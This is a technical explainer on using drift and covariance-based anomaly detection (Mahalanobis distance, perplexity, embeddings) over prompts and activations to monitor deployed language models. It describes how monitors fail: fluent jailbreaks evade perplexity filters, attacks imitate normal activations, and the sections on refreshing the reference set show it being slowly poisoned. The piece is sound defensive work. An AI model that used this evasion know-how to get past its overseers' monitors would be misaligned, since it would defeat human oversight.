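# Detecting drift and unusual covariance in model inputs and activations as a safety signal

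## What these detectors look for

Anomaly detection means recording what is normal and flagging departures from it. Factories use it to monitor production lines, and security teams use it to monitor computer networks. For a deployed AI model, the detector compares each new input, or the numbers the model computes while processing it, with those from a *reference set* of inputs that the operator takes to represent normal use. The main advantage of this method is that it requires no list of known attacks. Its main drawback is that it detects unusual inputs rather than harmful ones, so it may flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

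Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* that user feedback and human judgments of a model's answers may not arrive in time, or at all, and that a change in the incoming data can then serve as an early warning. They give everyday examples: a new topic in customer chats, spam that differs from the spam in the training data, and prompts unlike those developers tried before release.

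### Activations and how they vary together

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*, which can be treated as a vector, or a point in space. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) worked with models whose vectors have about 4,096 coordinates. They represented each input as one point, using the activations at the last token of the model's response, from a single layer in the middle or later part of the network. A reference set of inputs then forms a cloud of points, and the detector checks whether a new point belongs to it.

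The simplest description of a cloud uses its mean, its variances and its covariances. The mean is the average of each coordinate. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from that mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Covariance measures whether two coordinates deviate together. NIST's *Mean Vector and Covariance Matrix*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives the formula for n observations of X and Y, where x̄ and ȳ are the two means:

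cov(X, Y) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (n − 1)

The handbook calculates the covariance of length and width for five objects with lengths 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.1 and widths 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The products of each object's deviations from the mean length and mean width add up to 0.030, and dividing by four gives a covariance of 0.0075. It is positive because longer objects tend to be wider. A *covariance matrix* is the table of all such values, with the variances on its diagonal. For 4,096 coordinates, it contains 4,096 variances and almost 8.4 million distinct covariances.

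An example with two coordinates shows why those millions of extra numbers are useful. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on monitoring factories, uses data on two measured properties of a product. The first has a mean of 60.4 and a standard deviation of 14.9, and the second has a mean of 18.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. They rise and fall together, with a covariance of 103.1 and a correlation (the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations) of 0.92.

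Suppose a new item measures 75 on the first property, one standard deviation above the mean, and 11 on the second, one standard deviation below. About a third of the values in a bell curve lie at least that far out, so separate checks on the two properties would let the item through. But an item with 75 on the first property normally has about 25 on the second. The oddness of the pair shows up when both values are expressed in standard deviations and one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.92, this difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.92 = 0.16 across normal items, so its standard deviation is 0.4. The new item's difference is 2, or five standard deviations out. The Mahalanobis distance, which a later section builds up, extends this calculation to every direction at once. This item is invented, but in two of the textbook's twenty groups of measurements, each average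 is unremarkable by itself and the pair falls outside the normal range.

### Unusual inputs, drift and unusual processing

The simplest thing to flag is a single *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, one unlike those in the reference set. The detector scores each request separately, and the operator can block a flagged request or send it to a reviewer.

*Drift* is a change in the whole stream of inputs over time, and it can happen without any single strange input. Gupta and colleagues produced it artificially in a collection of newsgroup posts by raising or lowering the share from chosen categories, such as science, while each post remained ordinary. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking data, warns that a batch can also pass a drift test while containing a handful of real anomalies, because the rest of the batch dilutes them. The guide therefore treats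 checks for drift and checks for individual anomalies as complements. It also notes that, as in the two-coordinate example, testing a batch one feature at a time can miss a change in the relations between features, such as when noise that used to be independent across a sensor's channels becomes correlated.

The remaining kind of anomaly is in the model's processing, and can occur even when the input looks familiar. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the AI alignment research group ARC, introduced it with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system that predicts what the security cameras will show may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the attempt to tell such cases apart by examining the model's internals.

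*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives a more practical example. An image classifier may answer "airplane" because the picture has the features of an airplane, or because it contains a small checkerboard that an attacker has trained the model to associate with that answer. Such a hidden trigger is called a *backdoor*. Researchers test detectors on backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that develop deceptive reasoning on their own.

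A model may process an innocuous input abnormally and an outlier normally, as ARC notes. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) also distinguish between a model that maps inputs to unusual outputs and one that gives the expected outputs for abnormal reasons. Flagging the second kind may not require a full account of those reasons. But according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it does require confidence about what counts as a single mechanism inside a network, which is hard to achieve. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that did well on some tasks, but none that worked across all their models and tasks.

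Monitoring inputs can detect *covariate shift* but not *concept drift*. DataEval's guide writes the joint distribution of inputs X and correct outputs Y as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X), where P(X) describes which inputs arrive and how often, and P(Y | X) describes which output is correct for a given input. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and the correct labels stay the same, as when fog covers the road in front of a camera that learned from clear days. In concept drift, the inputs stay the same and the correct answers change, as when a new vehicle resembles an old class but belongs in a different one. Monitoring activations doesn't detect concept drift either, because a model with fixed weights computes the same activations from the same text even if the correct answer has changed. After an election changes the prime minister, for example, people still ask who the prime minister is in the same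 words, and only a comparison with correct answers will show that the model is now wrong.

### Why model normal use

The usual safeguard for a language model is a *safety classifier*, a second model trained on labelled examples to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. It is weak at detecting kinds of harm that the labels did not cover. This weakness is hard to measure because the makers of existing classifiers have already trained them on nearly every known harm. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on data that excluded seven types of failure. These included *jailbreaks* (prompts built to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse), lies about the use of software tools, insecure code and extreme flattery. They set the alarm threshold so that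 1% of familiar safe conversations triggered it. At that threshold, a classifier built on the Gemma 2 9B model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on, but an average of only 31.3% across the seven excluded types, and none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues tried adding more kinds of harm to the training data, training on six of the seven missing types and testing on the one left out. The added variety helped a good deal with hidden tool use and scheming, beyond what the similarity between the types could explain, but it made little difference for most of the others.

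Feng and colleagues write that a classifier checks whether a conversation looks safe, while an anomaly detector checks whether it looks like anything seen before. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker needs only one new kind of prompt outside the classifier's training data, while the defender has to keep extending a catalogue of harms. A detector based on a description of safe use does not have to anticipate the attack.

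### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each input an *anomaly score*, which is higher when the input is less like the reference set. Any score above a threshold raises an alarm. The operator chooses the threshold using *calibration data*, which are harmless inputs kept separate from the reference set. To aim for alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of the calibration scores lie above it.

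The same method of counting works for any detector that produces a score. The counts below, rounded to whole conversations, are calculated from the rates and dataset sizes that Feng and colleagues report for their Gemma classifier on jailbreaks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 270 | 313 | 583 |
| Safe conversations | 22 | 2,138 | 2,160 |

*Recall*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that raise an alarm, here 270 of 583, or 46%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that raise one, here 22 of 2,160, or 1%. Each rate is calculated from its own row, so neither depends on how common harmful inputs are. How common they are does affect how far an operator can trust an alarm, which the section on thresholds covers.

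A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks but disturb more harmless users. Researchers therefore also report the *AUROC*, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still have low recall at a low FPR. Chen and colleagues scored responses from the LLaMA3-8B model by Mahalanobis distance and got an AUROC of 0.913, but at an FPR of 5% the recall was only 41%. Ganguly and colleagues report the FPR at 95% recall, which is the share of safe prompts the detector flags by mistake when it catches 95% of harmful ones.

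On the same model, a simple classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on labelled harmful examples outperformed detection without labels, with an AUROC of 0.972 and a recall of 90% at the same FPR. The trained classifier is the better tool when the harms are known and examples exist.

### Strange but harmless, harmful but ordinary

Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms on 500 safe conversations that they had machine-translated into Swahili. Their classifier alone flagged none of them, but combining it with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%, even at a threshold that let through 99% of familiar safe conversations. Adding twenty harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarm rate to 7.6% without changing average recall on the harmful sets. This fix takes little data, but it works only for unfamiliar inputs of a kind that somebody has already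 noticed and judged harmless.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem without changing the language. When they added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, a detector's AUROCs on six models fell from between 0.762 and 0.937 to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the models the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rate harmless inputs as more unusual than harmful ones. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data brought every model to 0.962 or better, but this required labelled harmful examples, which the original detector did not need.

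Anomaly detection helps less when harmful replies resemble ordinary ones. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of one of their classifiers, flattering replies and replies in which the assistant tries to control the user lay along the same line as familiar conversations, so the anomaly detector added less there than elsewhere. Their explanation is that a network can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, so a reply that would startle a human reader produces normal activations. A trained classifier may still catch such replies. The Gemma version flagged 82.7% of the controlling ones.

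Many adversarial prompts surely deviate from typical language, but a plainly worded harmful request doesn't need to, so Ganguly and colleagues' claim that such prompts "must deviate" in order to work seems too strong. Keenan and colleagues also point to earlier work in which attackers crafted inputs that triggered harmful behaviour while imitating normal activations. *Trust The Typical* reports strong benchmark results, including a false positive rate of 2.0% at 95% recall on one collection of offensive posts, against 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the harmful and harmless texts in those tests came from different collections, so a detector could do well partly by telling the collections apart. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongly refused prompts than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, which is some evidence that their detector picks up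 more than the source of the text.

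## Choosing the signal to measure and the data that count as normal

An anomaly detector can flag only differences that appear in the numbers it compares. Those numbers can describe an input's wording, its meaning as a separate model encodes it, or the deployed model's computations.

### Perplexity

The cheapest signal is *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give the formula for a text x of n tokens:

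PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens) )

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

Perplexity works well against one family of jailbreaks, in which a program searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. The string usually looks like gibberish. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of the strings from GCG, a well-known method of this kind, had a perplexity above 1,000.

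Averaging over a long prompt can hide such a string. In a 200-token prompt, for example, 180 ordinary tokens might each have a probability of 1 in 20, and the attacker's 20 tokens might each have a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt would be only about 35, but the highest perplexity in a sliding ten-token window would be 5,000.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports tests of two perplexity filters, one applied to the whole prompt and the other to windows of text within it. The threshold was the highest perplexity found among plainly worded harmful requests, and both filters caught every machine-optimised prompt. When the optimisation also favoured low perplexity, the resulting prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed filter less often.

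With that threshold, the filters let every plainly worded harmful request through. Perplexity carries little information about harm, so a filter based on it is unlikely to catch an attacker who writes fluently. Pratap and colleagues ran a windowed filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, with six models and five thresholds, and it raised no alarms in the 3,000 resulting records.

Harmless text can also be surprising. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) lists technical documentation, multilingual text and jargon as examples, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds code, web addresses and mathematics. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested surprise as a signal using GPT-2, a small, old language model. They chose a threshold meant to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs, but on new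 text it flagged 33% of the harmless prompts and missed 99% of the jailbreaks.

An operator can make the signal more specific by fine-tuning the scoring model on normal use, as Feng and colleagues did with safe conversations. Their version worked best when the wording was odd throughout a reply, as in extreme flattery. It did poorly when only a few tokens revealed the failure, as in their example of an assistant that calls a mortgage calculator when a user asks for a pizza.

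Computing perplexity requires only the text and a small language model. If the deployed model supplies the probabilities, this can add almost no computation, because the model already calculates them.

### Embeddings from a separate encoder

An *embedding* is a vector that a separate model, the encoder, computes for a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Ganguly and colleagues use three encoders and measure where each new prompt's embedding lies relative to its nearest neighbours in the reference set.

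Embeddings can pick up fluent attacks that perplexity misses. Ganguly and colleagues tested embeddings on HILL, a jailbreak that rewrites harmful demands as a student's questions, and got an AUROC of 0.98. But in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a classifier trained on embeddings, innocent framing weakened the signal by moving harmful prompts into the region between the harmful and harmless clusters.

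Because an encoder needs only text, this method also works for a model that the operator reaches through an API. It also adds little delay. When Ganguly and colleagues rescored replies every 20 tokens during generation, the system slowed by 1.5% on a load of 500 prompts and by 6% on 5,000.

However, the encoder's output does not depend on the deployed model. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in that model that an ordinary word triggers, the encoder will place the triggering prompt among ordinary prompts, no matter how the model responds to it.

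### The model's own activations

Activations can reveal such differences in processing, but reading them requires access to the model's internals. Azov and colleagues' detector needs one pass through the model and no generated reply. An operator who hosts the model already does most of the computation for that pass to answer the request. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the detector took between 217 and 712 milliseconds on three small models. A rival method that generates eight replies per input took about 12.9 seconds.

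The best layer to measure differs between models. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well attention entropy, which is high when a token draws on many earlier tokens and low when it draws on few, separated harmful prompts from school mathematics problems at every layer of nine models. The best layers were mostly in the early to middle part of the network, but their exact depth varied. The peak AUROCs were close to 1, which probably overstates how well the signal detects harmful intent, since the two sets of prompts also differ in topic.

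Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also found that jailbreaks became separable in the early layers of eight models. They trained a classifier on labelled prompts and included no machine-optimised attacks. Azov and colleagues averaged scores over a range of layers, which they chose using validation data. For Gemma-3, the range was the first half of the network for text and the second half for images. For SmolVLM2, it was the second half for text and the last quarter for images.

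All three comparisons used labelled harmful examples. Anomaly detection is attractive because it doesn't depend on known attacks, and choosing a layer with such examples loses some of that independence. A reasonable compromise is to choose the layer using a few known kinds of attack and test it on others.

Most language models read from left to right, so only the last token's activations can draw on the whole text. Feng and colleagues compared the last token's activations with the average and the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens. They took the activations either from a pretrained Gemma 2 9B model or from the safety classifier they had trained from it. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for each detector combined with the classifier, averaged over eight test sets. Seven of the sets contain unfamiliar kinds of failure, and one contains the kind of unsafe conversation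 the classifier was trained on. The classifier alone averaged 38.8%.

| Source of activations | Average over tokens | Maximum | Last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Trained safety classifier | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Only the combination of the classifier and the last token made much difference. Feng and colleagues explain that training leads the classifier to concentrate safety information at the last token, because that is where it outputs its classification. They compared the six versions on the same test sets as their main results, so part of the advantage may come from choosing the version that scored best on those sets.

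Azov and colleagues also found that the last token worked better than averaging in three of four settings. On text, averaging produced false alarms on more than 80% of harmless inputs. The exception was Gemma-3 on images, where the last-token detector missed all 140 examples of one attack and averaging missed 24% of them.

A classifier's activations, though, represent the conversation, not how the deployed model arrived at its reply. An operator worried about backdoors or hidden reasoning needs activations from the deployed model itself. A later section compares the features researchers have tried for this purpose.

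A detector can also keep scoring tokens as the model generates them. Dang and colleagues compare attention entropy over recent tokens with its level at the end of the user's prompt. Their system uses the difference to dampen the model's internal updates instead of raising an alarm. When they removed the comparison with the prompt, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 77.8%. A value that is normal for one prompt can evidently be abnormal for another, so a detector that scores every token needs reference values from comparable positions and prompts.

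### How large and how varied the reference set should be

The number of normal examples needed depends on what the detector has to estimate. A covariance matrix computed from n examples can show variation in at most n − 1 directions. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions, so the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance, is undefined.

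One way to shrink the covariance matrix is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the reference set varies most. With 64 directions, the matrix has 2,080 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million. However, an attack that shows up only in a discarded direction can no longer be detected.

Detectors that avoid a full covariance matrix can work with less data. Ganguly and colleagues reduce each prompt to twelve numbers, four from each encoder, and their detector reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with 1,000 safe prompts. When they estimated a separate covariance around each reference point, the estimates became unstable and performance fell towards chance.

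Adding more normal examples of one kind doesn't make up for leaving out other kinds. Azov and colleagues set their thresholds for text almost entirely on multiple-choice exam questions, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. The Gemma-3 version had a false positive rate of 6% on a test set of reading questions, general instructions and hotel reviews.

Ganguly and colleagues' good result on OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, also depended on coverage, because they built the reference set for that test from 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. This is sensible for an operator who has such prompts, but the result is little evidence of how well a detector would work without them in its reference set.

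Choosing normal data also requires care when prompts come in several languages. Ganguly and colleagues report steady AUROCs across more than 14 languages, but they compared the harmful prompts in each language with one common set of safe prompts. Their test therefore doesn't show how often harmless prompts in each language would raise an alarm. The choice of signal also affects how much the reference set needs to cover. Feng and colleagues combined each of two detectors with the classifier. With no Swahili in the reference set, the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations, while the perplexity detector flagged only 10.9% of them.

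### Attacks inside the reference set

Operators usually draw the reference set from real traffic, which may contain attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose normal examples have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and one kind of attack sits 10 units from their mean. If such attacks make up 1% of the reference set, they raise the standard deviation to 1.4, and the next attack is only 7 standard deviations from the mean. At 5%, it is only 4. A detector based on nearest neighbours can fail with far fewer attacks in the reference set, because a handful of stored copies gives the next copy close neighbours.

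Ganguly and colleagues tested an extreme case, a dataset of paired chat replies in which the "safe" replies contained a lot of toxic text. No method did much better than chance. Some pairs differed by only a word or so, which would have made the test hard even with a clean reference set.

An operator can clean a reference set by removing everything an existing safety classifier flags, then having people read the highest-scoring examples that remain and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a large cluster of attacks may no longer score highly.

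### Refreshing it without absorbing an attack

Normal use changes, so the reference set has to change too. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add anomalies to it after confirming that they are benign. Automatic updates skip this confirmation, which a patient attacker could exploit.

Suppose a detector accepts any prompt within one unit of its nearest reference example, and the operator adds all accepted prompts to the reference set every night. An attacker who wants to send a prompt ten units away could send a harmless prompt one unit away on the first day, another two units away on the second, and so on. On the tenth day the detector would accept the target prompt, because each prompt was within one unit of the one added the night before. If the operator updated the reference set quarterly, the same attack would take more than two years, and reviewers would have a chance to notice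 it at each step.

A detector based on the mean is harder for attackers to shift, because ordinary traffic pulls the mean back toward its original value. Suppose attackers supply a share s of the accepted inputs, each three standard deviations beyond the current mean m, while ordinary inputs still average zero. If the operator keeps updating the mean but leaves the covariance fixed, the mean settles where m = s(m + 3), which gives m = 3s / (1 − s). A 5% share shifts the mean by only 0.16 standard deviations, but a 50% share shifts it by 3. An attacker could easily reach 50% if the operator kept a separate reference set for each customer.

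These are calculations, not records of real attacks, but Dang and colleagues designed their method to avoid the same problem on a smaller scale. They note that subtracting a continuously updated average can absorb a lasting shift, so they keep the baseline from the prompt fixed while the model writes its reply.

The practical defence is to hold new data for some weeks before adding it to the reference set, so that the operator can remove any attacks discovered in the meantime. The operator should also number each approved version, keep the first, and score every candidate set against both the first and the latest. Comparison with the first version can reveal a gradual shift made up of changes too small to notice between successive versions. Keeping old versions also lets the operator undo a bad update.

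The detector should be refit when the model changes, even if the traffic stays the same, because new weights compute different activations from the same text. The operator should therefore store the reference texts as well as their activations, and run the texts through the new model. When Azov and colleagues moved their detector to Gemma-4, they kept its general settings but computed new reference activations. Also recalibrating the threshold raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.62 to 0.79 for text and from 0.68 to 0.98 for images.

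### A specification for one deployment

A hypothetical bank hosts an assistant for customers who write in English and Spanish. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, and the bank already runs a trained safety classifier on each. The sizes and intervals below are judgments, and the bank should test them on its own data.

| Decision | Specification |
| --- | --- |
| Main signal | The classifier's final-layer activations at the last token of the conversation, reduced to 256 directions |
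| Second signal | The highest perplexity in any ten-token window of the customer's text, to catch machine-optimised strings |
| Reference set | 12,000 conversations from four weeks, about 47 per direction, with at least 500 for each language and each main use, and no more than five from one customer |
| Cleaning | Remove conversations that the classifier flags; staff read the 200 highest-scoring of the rest and 200 at random |
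| Calibration data | 3,000 reviewed harmless conversations from the following two weeks |
| Refresh | Every three months, from data held back for 30 days; staff review each candidate set and compare it with the first version |
| Refit | Recompute all activations and the threshold whenever the classifier changes |

If the bank replaces the assistant but keeps the classifier, the old activations remain valid for the old conversations. But the new assistant will write different replies, so the bank should run the stored customer messages through it, review a sample of the resulting conversations, and rebuild the reference set and threshold from the new conversations.

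## Scoring one input against the covariance of normal activations

Once the operator has chosen the activations and the reference set, the detector assigns each new vector a single anomaly score. This score is usually the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far the vector lies from the reference mean and gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal activations vary little.

### From a fitted Gaussian to a distance

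The distance comes from fitting a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the reference set. The fit needs only the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix C. At a point x with D coordinates, the fitted density is

p(x) = (2π)^(−D/2) |C|^(−1/2) exp(−d²/2)

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

where d is the Mahalanobis distance and |C|, the determinant of C, is the same number for every input. Taking logarithms gives

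d² = −2 log p(x) − D log(2π) − log |C|

Only the first term on the right depends on the input, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this relation in *How is BERT surprised?* to measure surprise inside three early language models. They fitted a Gaussian to each layer's token vectors from 1,000 ordinary English sentences, and scored pairs of sentences in which one was unacceptable. With the best model, RoBERTa, the unacceptable sentence got the higher surprise score in 83% of pairs.

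The distance also has a geometric meaning. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. The variance along the i-th direction is the eigenvalue λᵢ. *Whitening* takes a point's deviation from the mean along each direction, yᵢ, and divides it by the standard deviation √λᵢ. The reference set then has variance one in every direction and no correlations. The squared length of the whitened vector is

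Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ = d²

so the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance from the mean after whitening.

Suppose two coordinates each have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, and 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of √8, or 2.83, from the mean. But (2, 2) lies on the first diagonal, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(8/1.9) = 2.05, while (2, −2) lies on the second, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(8/0.1) = 8.94. This makes (2, 2) unremarkable but (2, −2) extremely rare, even though each of its coordinates is only two standard deviations from the mean.

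### Too many coordinates and too few examples

With fewer examples than coordinates, C has no inverse and the distance is undefined. With only somewhat more examples than coordinates, the distance is still unreliable, because the largest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small, and inverting C magnifies these errors (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004, *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*).

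Suppose 4,096 coordinates are uncorrelated with variance one, so the true variance is one in every direction. If the operator has 8,192 examples, the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The squared distance divides by these estimates, so a direction with an estimated variance of 0.09 counts more than eleven times as much as it should.

The same error makes new harmless inputs look more unusual than the reference examples. In this case, the average squared distance is about 4,096 for the examples used to estimate the covariance and about 8,200 for new inputs from the same distribution. A threshold set on the reference examples would therefore flag nearly every new input, so the calibration data have to be separate.

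Ledoit and Wolf's remedy is *shrinkage*. It mixes the estimated covariance matrix S with a much simpler one, in which every direction has the same variance m, the average of the estimated variances:

C* = ρ m I + (1 − ρ) S

Here I is the identity matrix and ρ is a weight between zero and one. The eigenvectors stay the same, but each eigenvalue moves toward the average eigenvalue, m. If m is 1 and ρ is 0.1, an estimated variance of 10 becomes 9.1 and one of zero becomes 0.1, so the inverse exists.

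The best weight is ρ = β² / (α² + β²), where β² is the expected squared error of S and α² is the squared difference between the true covariance matrix and mI. Both depend on the true matrix, which is unknown, so Ledoit and Wolf estimate the weight from the data. In their simulations, the method worked well with as few as 20 observations and 20 variables. The scikit-learn documentation page *Covariance estimation* describes a ready-made Python function for it.

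This weight minimises the error in the covariance matrix, which is a different goal from catching anomalies. Suppose the average variance is 1 but one direction has a true variance of 0.01. With ρ = 0.1, shrinkage raises that variance to 0.109, so the distance calculated for an anomaly in that direction is less than a third of the correct value. An operator should start with the calculated weight and try smaller ones on test attacks.

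Ledoit and Wolf's method is also sensitive to extreme examples, because S is. *Robust Shrinkage Estimation of High-dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Chen, Wiesel and Hero, 2010) divides each centred example by its length before estimating the covariance, then repeatedly reweights the examples and shrinks the result. In simulations with 100 variables and heavy-tailed data (which has more extreme values than Gaussian data), this estimate was much more accurate than Ledoit and Wolf's. It lost very little accuracy when the data were Gaussian.

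Another remedy is to keep only the leading principal components, but this may discard the directions most useful for detecting anomalies. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) tested this on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The first nine of 512 directions held about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy. But those nine detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.881, while the other 503 reached 0.941, slightly higher than all 512.

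Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite pattern. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, and the anomalies were CIFAR-10 photographs, which stood out in the 120 directions of highest variance and looked normal in the rest. The two studies used different networks, but the kind of anomaly may also explain the difference. House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles, so they may produce unusual values in directions where normal photographs vary little, whereas a new kind of animal mostly combines familiar features in a new way.

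Nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will occur, so an operator who keeps 256 directions should also record the squared length of the part of each activation vector that lies outside them. Computing this requires no covariance matrix, and an unusually large value indicates a departure from normal in the discarded directions.

The crudest remedy is to keep the variances and set every covariance to zero. *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (2024) recommends this diagonal matrix, or the identity matrix, when there are more dimensions than examples. A diagonal matrix is easy to estimate, but in the earlier example it gives (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same distance, 2.83. The resulting distance therefore can't detect inputs whose coordinates are each normal but abnormal in combination.

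Operators can combine these remedies. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks while a language model writes its reply, reduces the activations to their principal components and then applies shrinkage to the covariance matrix in that smaller space. It measures Mahalanobis distance to both a harmless and a harmful reference set, so it requires examples of attacks.

### One mean per class

A single Gaussian describes a single cloud, but normal activations may form several. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, worked with image classifiers, whose training data have class labels. They calculated a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix for all the classes, then scored each input by its distance from the nearest class mean:

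C = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − μ_c(i)) (xᵢ − μ_c(i))ᵀ

score(x) = minimum over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

N is the number of reference examples and c(i) is the class of example i. C describes the spread within classes, because each example's deviation is from its own class mean. The covariance of the whole dataset would also include the distances between classes, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Sharing one matrix also requires less data, because it pools examples from all the classes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that a separate matrix for each class would require more examples than coordinates in every class.

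Lee and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using images of house numbers as anomalies. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the basic score caught 54.5% of the house numbers. Two additions raised this to 96.4%. One combined the scores from all layers in a weighted sum. The other changed each image slightly to move it toward the nearest class mean, which separated normal images from anomalies more clearly. Neither transfers easily to language models, because fitting the layer weights requires examples of anomalies or substitutes for them, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can.

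The class means may contribute less than intended. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced them with one overall mean and used the covariance of the whole dataset, and the AUROC on the same test was 0.939 either way. This is encouraging for language models, whose inputs don't come with class labels.

Some safety classifiers do supply classes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes one that calculates a mean for safe prompts, one for unsafe prompts, and a covariance matrix shared by both classes. It treats a prompt far from both means as out-of-distribution. A familiar kind of attack is close to the unsafe mean and gets a low anomaly score, so the classifier has to catch it.

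### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues noticed that many directions vary in the same way in every class and reveal nothing about whether an input belongs to any of them. These directions still add to the distance. To cancel them out, they subtract the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. With squared distances written MD, the *relative Mahalanobis distance* for class k is

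RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD₀(x)

where MD_k uses the mean of class k with the shared covariance matrix, and MD₀ uses the overall mean and overall covariance. The anomaly score is the smallest RMD_k across the classes.

An invented example with two classes shows what each score detects. The class means are (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and within each class the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Over all the data, the mean is (0, 0) and the variance of the first coordinate is 26, because it includes the distance between the class means. The table gives squared distances.

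| Point | Single Gaussian | Nearest class mean | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 0), the centre of a class | 0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| (5, 10), far out in the second coordinate | 100.96 | 100 | −0.96 |

The single Gaussian gives its lowest possible score to the point halfway between the classes, where there are almost no normal data. The distance to the nearest class mean detects both anomalies. The relative distance detects the point between the classes but gives (5, 10) the same score as the centre of a class, although that point is ten standard deviations out.

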